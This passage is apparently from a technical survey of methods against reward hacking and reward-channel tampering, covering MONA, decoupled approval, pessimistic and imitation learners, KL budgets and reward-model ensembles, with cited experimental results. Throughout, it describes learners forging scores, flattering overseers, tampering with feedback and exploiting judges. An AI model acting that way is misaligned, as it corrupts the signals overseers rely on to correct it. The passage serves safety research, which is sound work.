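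In a version where the learner needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer lookahead remained safe. This agrees with the office formula, in which a slower seizure allows a longer episode. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers will not know in advance how many steps the easiest real hack takes.

The overseer's job in the camera experiment is unusually easy. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random errors to see how much accuracy mattered. With large errors, the learner needed longer lookahead to do the task well, but at some lengths it still did so without blocking the camera. Real overseers' errors may not be random, especially if a learner can influence them.

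### When approval follows results

A manager might want to see how a plan turns out before approving its first step. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan environment. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and training used the resulting score as approval for the summary. Although the learner looked only one step ahead, multi-step hacking soon returned. The learner again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to that tone.

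An overseer who personally completes the task and then approves the first step based on the result has the same weakness if the learner can nudge the overseer into finishing a hack. Delegating the estimate to a more capable forecaster can also fail. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning the signal. Approval is safest when it depends on whether an action would help the overseer's own plan, but this also restricts the learner most.

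Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but none to influence later ones. The office assistant would therefore still have a reason to flatter the manager in the message the manager is judging. In the programming environment, the model could check for the inputs in its tests and return the expected answer for each, which takes only the second step. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA does not prevent this.

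Recent training results show that a learner can easily exploit the judge of a single step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains language models on scores from a reward model, a program that estimates how good a reply is. The scores kept rising while results on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined. Some tricks, such as piling up questions in one reply, appeared both in training on single replies and in training on whole conversations.

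### Separating an action from its own approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), published five years before MONA, addressed another weakness of approval. If an action corrupts the approval channel before its own approval arrives, even a one-step learner has an incentive to take it.

Their learner draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the overseer about the second. Training uses the answer only to adjust the probability of the second action. Suppose the office assistant works honestly half the time and forges half the time. The manager's true approval is 0.8 for honest work and 0.2 for forging, and a forgery adds 1 to the next score.

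| Action under judgement | True approval | Average score when the assistant has just taken that action | Average score when it draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Forging | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

With ordinary approval, forging looks better than honest work by 0.4. With decoupled approval, forgery raises both scores by 0.5 on average, because it is equally likely whichever action the assistant asks about. Honest work therefore keeps its true advantage of 0.6. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update to the policy is then the same as it would be without corruption, even if the overseer doesn't detect the forgery.

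The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where a learner collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the learner's feedback, so the learner can change that feedback by moving the blocks. A network trained with the true rewards provided the approval.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
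| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time. Without decoupling, learners trained this way still moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple, but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of a learner with a secure channel. Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary reinforcement learner when a trained detector flagged tampering. The learner tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

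These results average only two training runs per learner. The proof also requires that a forgery shift every answer by the same amount. A program breaks this condition if it enters a 1 whenever the assistant asks about forging and a 0 whenever it asks about honest work. In the office illustration, forging would then average 0.6 and honest work 0.4. Persuasion may have a similar effect, because if the assistant convinces an operator that flattery is harmless, the operator will approve of flattery in particular.

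Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in purpose to MONA but reliant on stronger assumptions. The two could work together, with MONA keeping the learner from preparing later hacks and decoupled approval keeping an action from raising its own score through a general corruption of the feedback channel.

### What short horizons cost

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval it receives perfectly predicts the future reward of an optimal policy. If the approval is instead based on the future reward an expert would get, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The learner can therefore choose each step better than a person would, but it relies on people to foresee where the steps lead.

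An agent trained with MONA will probably not find plans whose value no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which leading players first thought was a mistake and which later proved brilliant. Surprising moves are welcome in Go because the rules define victory exactly, but a manager in an office may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from one that only exploits the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities and better monitoring for current ones.

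Designers can compromise by letting the learner count the rewards of the next few steps and adding approval at the end. Unlike discounting, this gives rewards beyond the limit no direct influence. But a shorter limit is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a learner that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A learner with a short horizon can also find the first part of a long hack by chance, because that part is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less likely than finding the hack by deliberate planning, but because it is possible, they cannot prove that MONA excludes multi-step hacking.

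The size of each step also matters, because a single message to an operator might contain a complete, carefully constructed deception, and a single program might carry out thousands of operations. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Steps may have to be smaller for a more capable learner.

### Adding pessimism to a limited learner

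Pessimism would make BoMAI less dependent on its memory penalty. BoMAI plans with its most probable model, so a single dangerous model can mislead it by ranking first. Suppose the memory-cell model is 32 times as probable as the model in which reward is the number the operator enters. A pessimistic version with a $\beta$ of 0.98 would keep both in its top set, because it drops the less probable model only at odds above 49 to 1. In the less probable model, time spent tricking the operator into altering the memory later earns nothing, so ordinary work has a better worst case than tampering.

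It could also help early on, before BoMAI's theorem offers any protection. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against unprecedented events covers a learner's whole lifetime if $\beta$ is high enough, while BoMAI's guarantee holds only from some unknown episode onward.

The episode limit in turn strengthens pessimism where it was weak, against tampering plans that take many steps to work. If only reward from the next 100 steps counts, the assistant has no reason to send an email that leads to an altered scoring program 500 steps later.

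Shorter episodes also increase the share of reward that a quiet test forfeits. In the distal model, a failed test forfeits one step of honest reward, or $0.8/m$ per step when averaged over an episode of $m$ steps. This margin is 0.008 for 100 steps, 0.08 for ten and 0.8 for one. An approximate planner that fails to detect the smallest of these differences could still detect the others. If a test forfeits no reward and nobody notices it, the margin is zero at any episode length.

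Neither boxing nor an episode limit stops a confident learner from taking an immediate reward by familiar means. Once the distal model has left the top set, an assistant with a one-step horizon gains 0.2 by getting an unearned perfect score, and it will do so if one flattering message is enough. But it has no reason to lock the operator out afterwards, because controlling the channel would protect only later rewards, which do not count toward its objective.

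## Imitating a person instead of maximising reward

An imitation learner, or imitator, tries to choose each action with the same probability as a particular person, the demonstrator, would in the same situation. In the office, the demonstrator is the manager, and the imitator predicts what the manager would do next and does it. The operator may go on typing scores, but the imitator uses them only as clues to the manager's next action. Because it has no reward to maximise, it would gain nothing by altering a score, even if it had learned exactly how.

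An imitator does not weigh the consequences of its actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that it does not even need to learn how its environment works.

An imitator can still tamper if the manager it copies would. A manager who quietly raises one score in a thousand teaches the imitator to do the same. Even very rare tampering matters if the imitator handles far more tasks than the manager. If the manager handles 50 tasks a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering on each, the manager tampers on average once in 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. A perfect imitator that handles 50,000 tasks a day tampers about once every 20 days.

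A good demonstrator is no help if the imitator predicts badly. One wrong action can lead to a situation that the manager would never have created, where the imitator has no examples to follow and is more likely to go wrong again. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell about imitators that train in episodes of $T$ steps. If such an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator encounters, the bound on its errors in the situations its own actions lead to is $T^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the length of an episode quadruples the bound. Earlier theory of this kind also assumed that the environment restarts, but the office assistant cannot restart a relationship with a client.

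### Asking when the leading models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for environments that never restart. It keeps a set of demonstrator models, which it updates in the same way as the pessimistic learner updates its mentor-models. It ranks them by posterior weight and takes the $n$th model, $\pi_n$, seriously if

$$w(\pi_n \mid h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} w(\pi_m \mid h_{<t})$$

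The designers choose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A model counts as a leading model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets more models qualify and makes the imitator more cautious. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, at most 100 models can qualify.

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 only if the leading models agree. Whatever is left over is $\theta_t$, the probability of asking the demonstrator to act:

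$$\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi\ \text{leading}} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_t = 1-\sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose the operator has mistyped a score. The manager will either email the operator or change the stored score directly. The imitator has two leading models of the manager.

| | Email the operator | Change the stored score | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager (weight 0.7) | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
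| Hasty manager (weight 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator (weighted average) | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator (lowest probabilities) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If the manager is careful, the ordinary imitator changes the score about three times as often as the manager would. The cautious imitator changes it on its own initiative with probability 0.05. It asks the manager with probability 0.35, and a careful manager then changes the score with probability 0.05, so the total probability of a change is $0.05+0.35\times0.05$, or 0.0675. If the manager is hasty, the total is 0.19, well below the manager's own 0.40. If one leading model gave the change a probability of 0, the cautious imitator would never make it on its own initiative.

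Each time the manager answers by emailing, the careful model's weight relative to the hasty model's grows by a factor of about 1.6. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the hasty model drops out after nine such answers, and the imitator stops asking about mistyped scores.

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented travel agency, where a consultant recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing yes or no for each of four features, such as a Michelin star. The imitator started with about 530,000 models of how the consultant chooses. A client left if the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of their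 requests alone. This was an easy case, because the consultant's true policy was one of the models and the computer could calculate each model's weight exactly.

### How often it asks, and what stays unlikely

Let $\pi^d$ be the demonstrator's true policy, $w(\pi^d)$ its prior weight and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that if $\pi^d$ is among the imitator's models, then

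$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink, although the imitator may never stop asking. The bound is very loose. For the travel agency, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the imitator asked 487 times. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound exists.

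The other guarantees hold only while the true policy is a leading model. It always remains one with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, so to guarantee at most a 1% risk of failure, the designers have to set $\alpha$ to a hundredth of the true policy's weight, which they can only estimate. If it took 100 bits to describe the manager, which is surely too few for a person, $\alpha$ would be about $8\times10^{-33}$ and $s$ would exceed $10^{128}$. As with the pessimistic learner, an initial period of demonstrations can raise the true policy's weight before the imitator starts to act.

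While the true policy is a leading model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the manager would. Asking adds at most $\theta_t$ times the manager's probability, so at each step an action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as it would be with the manager in charge. These factors multiply over time, so if the probabilities of asking never added up to more than 5, no event could become more than $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the manager would have at most about a one-in-7,000 chance under the imitator.

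Nobody can guarantee such a small total, so the theorem about unlikely events is weaker. Suppose the manager, acting alone for $t$ steps, would cause some event with probability $p$. Let $q$ be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy remains a leading model. The proof shows that

$$p \;\ge\; q\,\exp\!\Big(-\big(t^2 s/q\big)^{1/3}\Big)$$

As $p$ approaches 0, $q$ must too, but very slowly. With two actions, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a true policy with a weight of 0.1, $s$ is about $5\times10^{11}$. To be sure that $q$ is below 1% over 1,000 steps, the firm would need a $p$ of less than about $10^{-1{,}600{,}000}$. In practice, the theorem is therefore useful only for events that the manager would never cause. If $p$ is 0, then $q$ is 0. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's corollary about actions the mentor would never take, the theorem doesn't require a program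 that can recognise the event.

The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A fraudster who sends false invoices only to offices run by machines would break this assumption.

### Maximising reward close to a trusted policy

An imitator aims to do the work as well as the manager and no better. The firm could instead let a learner maximise reward but keep it close to what the manager would do. Developers of language models already use a version of this method. They start with a base policy, a model trained to predict human text, then train it further on rewards while penalising it for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence. For a learner's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\rho$,

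$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

KL divergence measures, in nats, how much evidence an observer watching actions chosen by $\pi$ gets, on average, that they came from $\pi$ and not from $\rho$. For a whole episode, the sum runs over every possible sequence of actions instead of over single actions.

The divergence between two policies depends on their order. Suppose the base policy forges a score with a probability of one in a million and the learner forges half the time. The learner's divergence from the base policy is 6.2 nats, but the base policy's divergence from the learner is only 0.7. Developers use the first measure because it heavily penalises a learner for often doing what the base policy rarely does. If the base policy never forges, any chance that the learner forges makes this divergence infinite.

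A penalty can still be too weak when a lot of reward is at stake. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base policy's probability for each outcome $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, where $r(x)$ is the reward measured in units of the penalty. In a 1,000-step episode, seizing the reward channel with certain success gained the office assistant 190 units more than honest work. If one unit of reward offsets one nat of divergence, the best policy's odds of seizure over honest work are $e^{190}$, or about $10^{82}$, times the base policy's. Designers can avoid this by setting a fixed limit on the total divergence.

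Quantilisation is a simpler way to limit how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action above the cut-off gets a probability of $P(x)/q$, where $P(x)$ is its probability in the trusted distribution, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $q$ is 1% and the manager would tamper with a probability of one in a million, the quantiliser tampers with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 choices, however, the risk can reach almost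 10%. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open when such an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

### How a new event loosens the constraint

The firm cannot look up the manager's probabilities, so it would have to keep the learner close to an imitator of the manager. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even with an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable model of the person it imitates.

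A learner can have a small KL divergence from an imitator, and the manager can too, while the learner's divergence from the manager is large. Suppose the manager never forges a score, and the imitator forges one with probability 1% but otherwise matches the manager. The manager's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the manager, because the learner sometimes does something the manager never does.

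The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how much inhuman behaviour a small budget can allow. Let $E$ be a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the first email from Iceland. For any model of the manager, another model makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts that the manager will do whatever earns nearly the most reward. The two models fit the manager's record equally well, so their relative weights stay fixed. If the second model takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first model's weight. This holds for every model of the manager, so once the email arrives, the imitator $\xi$ gives each series of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy $\pi^*$ gives it. Hence

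$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}$$

The extra bits describe how to recognise $E$, how to add up rewards, how to search for a good policy and when to stop searching. If there are 30 of them, a budget of 21 nats lets the learner pursue nearly maximal reward for the rest of its life, however long that is.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses a similar construction to make a pessimistic learner avoid $E$. Here the imitator cannot rule out that the manager would seize the reward channel after $E$, and a reward-maximising learner can exploit this uncertainty.

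The learner can also save its whole budget by copying the imitator until a simple new event occurs. More demonstrations do little to prevent this, because some simple new event always lies ahead, even if it is only a step whose number has a short description, such as step $2^{40}$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets.

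Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance does not solve the problem. Total variation is calculated by subtracting one policy's probabilities from the other's, so raising an action's probability from 0 to 1% counts as a small change, even if the action is a forgery. The same change would make KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy is the demonstrator's own.

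The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within a modest budget. Whether that policy tampers depends on Cohen's earlier assumptions, especially that the learner could take lasting control of its reward and that no other behaviour would earn it as much reward.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral without this training served as both the base policy and the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time.

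The researchers first applied a constant penalty per token for divergence. Once the learner found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the learner from getting started. They then built a policy whose total divergence over an episode could not exceed a fixed budget. They trained three learners with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of those four because it had learned too little.

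With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, which the rating program treated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. Silence takes up few tokens, so more replies fit into the episode. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, and staying silent cost almost nothing. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts in pairs:

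| Comparison | Share in which the first was judged better | Share in which the first was judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the learner stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

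They also doubled the length of an episode without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. They advise developers to watch the total divergence of an episode, not the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a reward maximiser can use a small budget to turn an imitator toward simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, since silence would be simple whatever reward it earned. The teacher had no reward channel to seize. The experiment used only six trained policies and one task.

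### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with the cautious one from 2021. As long as the true policy is among its leading models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the manager would. Whatever policy $\pi$ the learner follows, then,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^i)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^d)$$

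If a learner's divergence from the cautious imitator is within its budget, its divergence from the manager is therefore within that budget too. In the example of the mistyped score, a learner that always changed the stored score would diverge from the ordinary imitator by 1.9 nats and from the cautious one by 3.0 nats. A budget of 2 nats would allow this behaviour if divergence were measured from the ordinary imitator, but not if it were measured from the cautious one. If any leading model gives forging a probability of 0, no finite limit on divergence from the cautious imitator allows it.

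Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator excludes only what it knows the manager would never do, and the cautious imitator also excludes anything the manager might never do.

When the leading models disagree strongly, there may be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator, so the learner has to ask for help instead of acting. The budget also has to be small if the manager has any chance of tampering. A learner that stays within 10 nats of the manager's true policy can still raise the probability of an action from one in a million to about 76%. To keep that probability below 1%, the firm would have to set the budget at about 0.08 nats for the learner's entire lifetime.

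Nobody has tested the proposal, because no one knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a practical model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the leading models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility. If all the models were wrong about the manager in the same way, their predictions would agree and the learner would not ask.

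### What imitation gives up

Any method that holds a learner back everywhere also holds it back where tampering is impossible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this objection to methods that optimise less strongly, citing Taylor's work, and describes them as unlikely to be cost-effective. Pure imitation holds the learner back even more, because it copies the manager's bad habits as closely as the good ones.

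Cohen and Hutter compare imitation with their pessimistic learner in an informal appendix. They accept that an imitator could also be expected to approach the mentor's performance while asking the mentor less and less often, and that it would mostly act as the mentor would. They think the main advantage of pessimism is that a pessimistic learner could do significantly better than some mentors.

They prove this only for the coin-tossing mentor. Their general theorem guarantees only that the learner eventually matches its mentor, which a successful imitator would also do. Asymptotic optimality, the one stronger guarantee proved for general environments, requires dangerous exploration.

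The rest of their argument is informal. A learner with a $\beta$ of 0 plans with its single most probable world-model, so it should perform nearly as well as possible. People seem to fall well short of that. If performance does not drop suddenly as $\beta$ rises, a more pessimistic learner should still do modestly better than a human mentor.

But performance can drop suddenly, for the same reason that protection against tampering can end suddenly. Suppose the assistant finds a schedule that earns 0.9 per step instead of the manager's 0.8. One world-model, with a weight of 0.02, predicts that the new schedule will drive the clients away and end all reward. The other, with a weight of 0.98, predicts that the schedule will work. With a $\beta$ of 0.97, the assistant ignores the unfavourable model and adopts the new schedule. With a $\beta$ of 0.99, it keeps to the manager's schedule and gets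 none of the improvement. Cohen and Hutter leave the comparison between learner and mentor in complex environments to experiments.

An imitator can still be more useful than its skill suggests, since a firm can run many copies of it at any hour. The firm gives up little by imitating a manager whose work is already close to the best possible, but it gives up the most where the manager would never think of the best plan. Cohen and colleagues expect their combination of reward and cautious imitation to outperform people, but they acknowledge that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman learner achieves.

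## Experiments on pessimistic reward estimates and on tampering

No experiment tests the idealised versions of these agents, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic learner and the Golden Handcuffs agent, because no practical computer can run them. Researchers have instead tested simpler systems that lower a reward estimate when it looks unreliable, and have observed trained language models exploiting or altering their scoring. The experiments with MONA and KL budgets described above limited a learner's foresight or its distance from a base policy, but did not make its reward estimates more cautious.

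An experiment can provide evidence about a learner's beliefs about the source of its reward, about its motives, or only about its behaviour. The confidence threshold concerns beliefs, since a pessimistic learner tampers once the proximal model's weight alone exceeds $\beta$. Counting tampering attempts cannot test this, because a learner may tamper out of confidence, lack of caution, or a habit of cheating learned in training.

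### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Accuracy improves at first as $N$ grows, but eventually falls because a larger pool contains more answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as a long and methodical layout.

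Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on answers that the language model typically writes. The network does this poorly on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the system uses

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

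where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ is the network's squared error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the accuracy with 512 answers per question, with the best accuracy at any $N$ in brackets.

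| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer, which is closer to imitation than to cautious reward maximisation. Part of the gain may also come from penalising unfamiliar formatting rather than bad reasoning. In one example, a wrong answer in the wrong format ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because of its format.

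The networks that reproduced the reward model's features most closely led to slightly lower accuracy, because they also did this well for unusual answers, so the penalty no longer singled those answers out. A neural network approximation of the Golden Handcuffs agent could have the same problem, since that agent also has to recognise what is new.

Like the theorem on unprecedented events, the penalty discourages novelty, but a high enough score can outweigh it. The penalty gives no protection against an exploit that the language model already uses often, because that exploit looks typical. The language model had no reward channel to seize and was not choosing answers for their scores, so the results are about how a selection procedure behaves, not about a learner's beliefs or motives.

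### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a learner that does pursue reward. It moves around a grid where the goal pays 10 and each step costs 0.1. Some cells are traps that pay 4 although the true objective penalises visiting them. The learner keeps five estimates of each action's value and also receives reward judgements from three simulated annotators. With the settings in the main experiments, it scores an action by

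$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' judgements.

On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. Singha's learner visited them 274 times, 93.6% less often. Three established methods that add caution in other ways did no better than DQN. One of them lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, which does little to keep the learner out of a trap it has already visited thousands of times.

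Singha made one annotator five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, which made the task easier because disagreement among the annotators helped to mark the cells the learner should avoid. An operator who overlooks a forgery would not provide that warning. A version without annotators is closer to the office example, and on the smallest grid it still reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4.

It is also unclear from the reported figures how well the learner did its task. On the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps of an episode without reaching the goal or a trap. Its average observed return was 9.1, which fits a learner that reaches the goal. Singha gives the average gap between the two returns as 3.2, but it must be at least 13.1, the difference between the two averages. For the ten-by-ten grid, another comparison reports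 141 trap visits for the baseline and 10 for Singha's learner, also over the last 100 episodes.

When values are negative, the formula makes an action look better the less certain the learner is about it, because greater uncertainty means dividing by a larger number, which brings a negative value closer to zero. Rewards in the office are never negative, but a firm that used penalties would need a different rule.

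Singha also reports that, in a simulated walking task, ordinary learners reached returns of about 350 while the cautious learner stayed near 110. The cautious learner's lower return counts as a success only if returns well above 110 come from exploiting the simulator. Singha supports that interpretation with a separately trained walker that avoided jerky movements and averaged a return of about 108.

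The experiments measure behaviour in all these tasks. The five estimates can differ in how much reward they predict for an action, but in all of them the quantity to maximise is the received reward. Unlike a distal model, none of them represents the possibility that a corrupted reward does not count.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Two studies from 2023 combined several reward models, which came closer to planning with a top set. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

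They tried the average of the five scores, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and the lowest score:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(q,a)=\min_i R_i(q,a)$$

Here $R_i$ is the score that the $i$th reward model gives to answer $a$ to question $q$. As the number of answers per question grew to 12,500, quality did not eventually decline when answers were selected by the lowest score or with the penalty for disagreement, but it did with the plain average when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

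Coste and colleagues note that using the lowest score from several reward models protects against an exploit as long as at least one of the models does not overrate it. A distal model in the top set protects a pessimistic learner in the same way.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how often a group of reward models contains such a dissenting member. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. Groups whose members came from different language models worked best. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model preferred the summary selected by such a group to the original model's summary in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for a group built on one language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

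Even the more varied groups failed to prevent five exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. About 8% of the answers in the training data for a helpful assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the assistant's answers did. In one task, summaries roughly doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so neither their average score nor their disagreement revealed the exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a group of models can show uncertainty near the cases it was trained to separate, but far from the training data the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

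The same problem appeared in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where several language models evaluated each answer. Using several evaluators made the reward steadier than using one, but after long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell. The trained model appeared to have found strategies that scored well with all its evaluators.

Reward models that share an error cause the same problem in practice as a top set in which every world-model predicts that tampering increases reward. Suppose the firm trains five reward models on the scores the assistant has received, including an afternoon of false perfect scores caused by a software fault. The models predict between 0.93 and 0.99 for a forged score. Even the lowest prediction is higher than the 0.8 for honest work, so the cautious rule also favours forgery. Training fifty more models on the same scores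 would probably not help.

The idealised learner's prior already contains a distal model, so raising $\beta$ can bring that model into consideration. A new random seed changes how a reward model fits the data but leaves the data the same. To include a distal model in its ensemble, the firm would have to build at least one member differently, for example by training it on the operator's later opinion of the work. Even then, the assistant might be able to influence that opinion or how the firm records it.

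These ensemble experiments concern errors in reward estimates, so they are relevant only to beliefs about which answers deserve a high score. They do not test beliefs about the source of reward, or whether a trained model would take control of that source.

### Language models that exploit or alter their scoring

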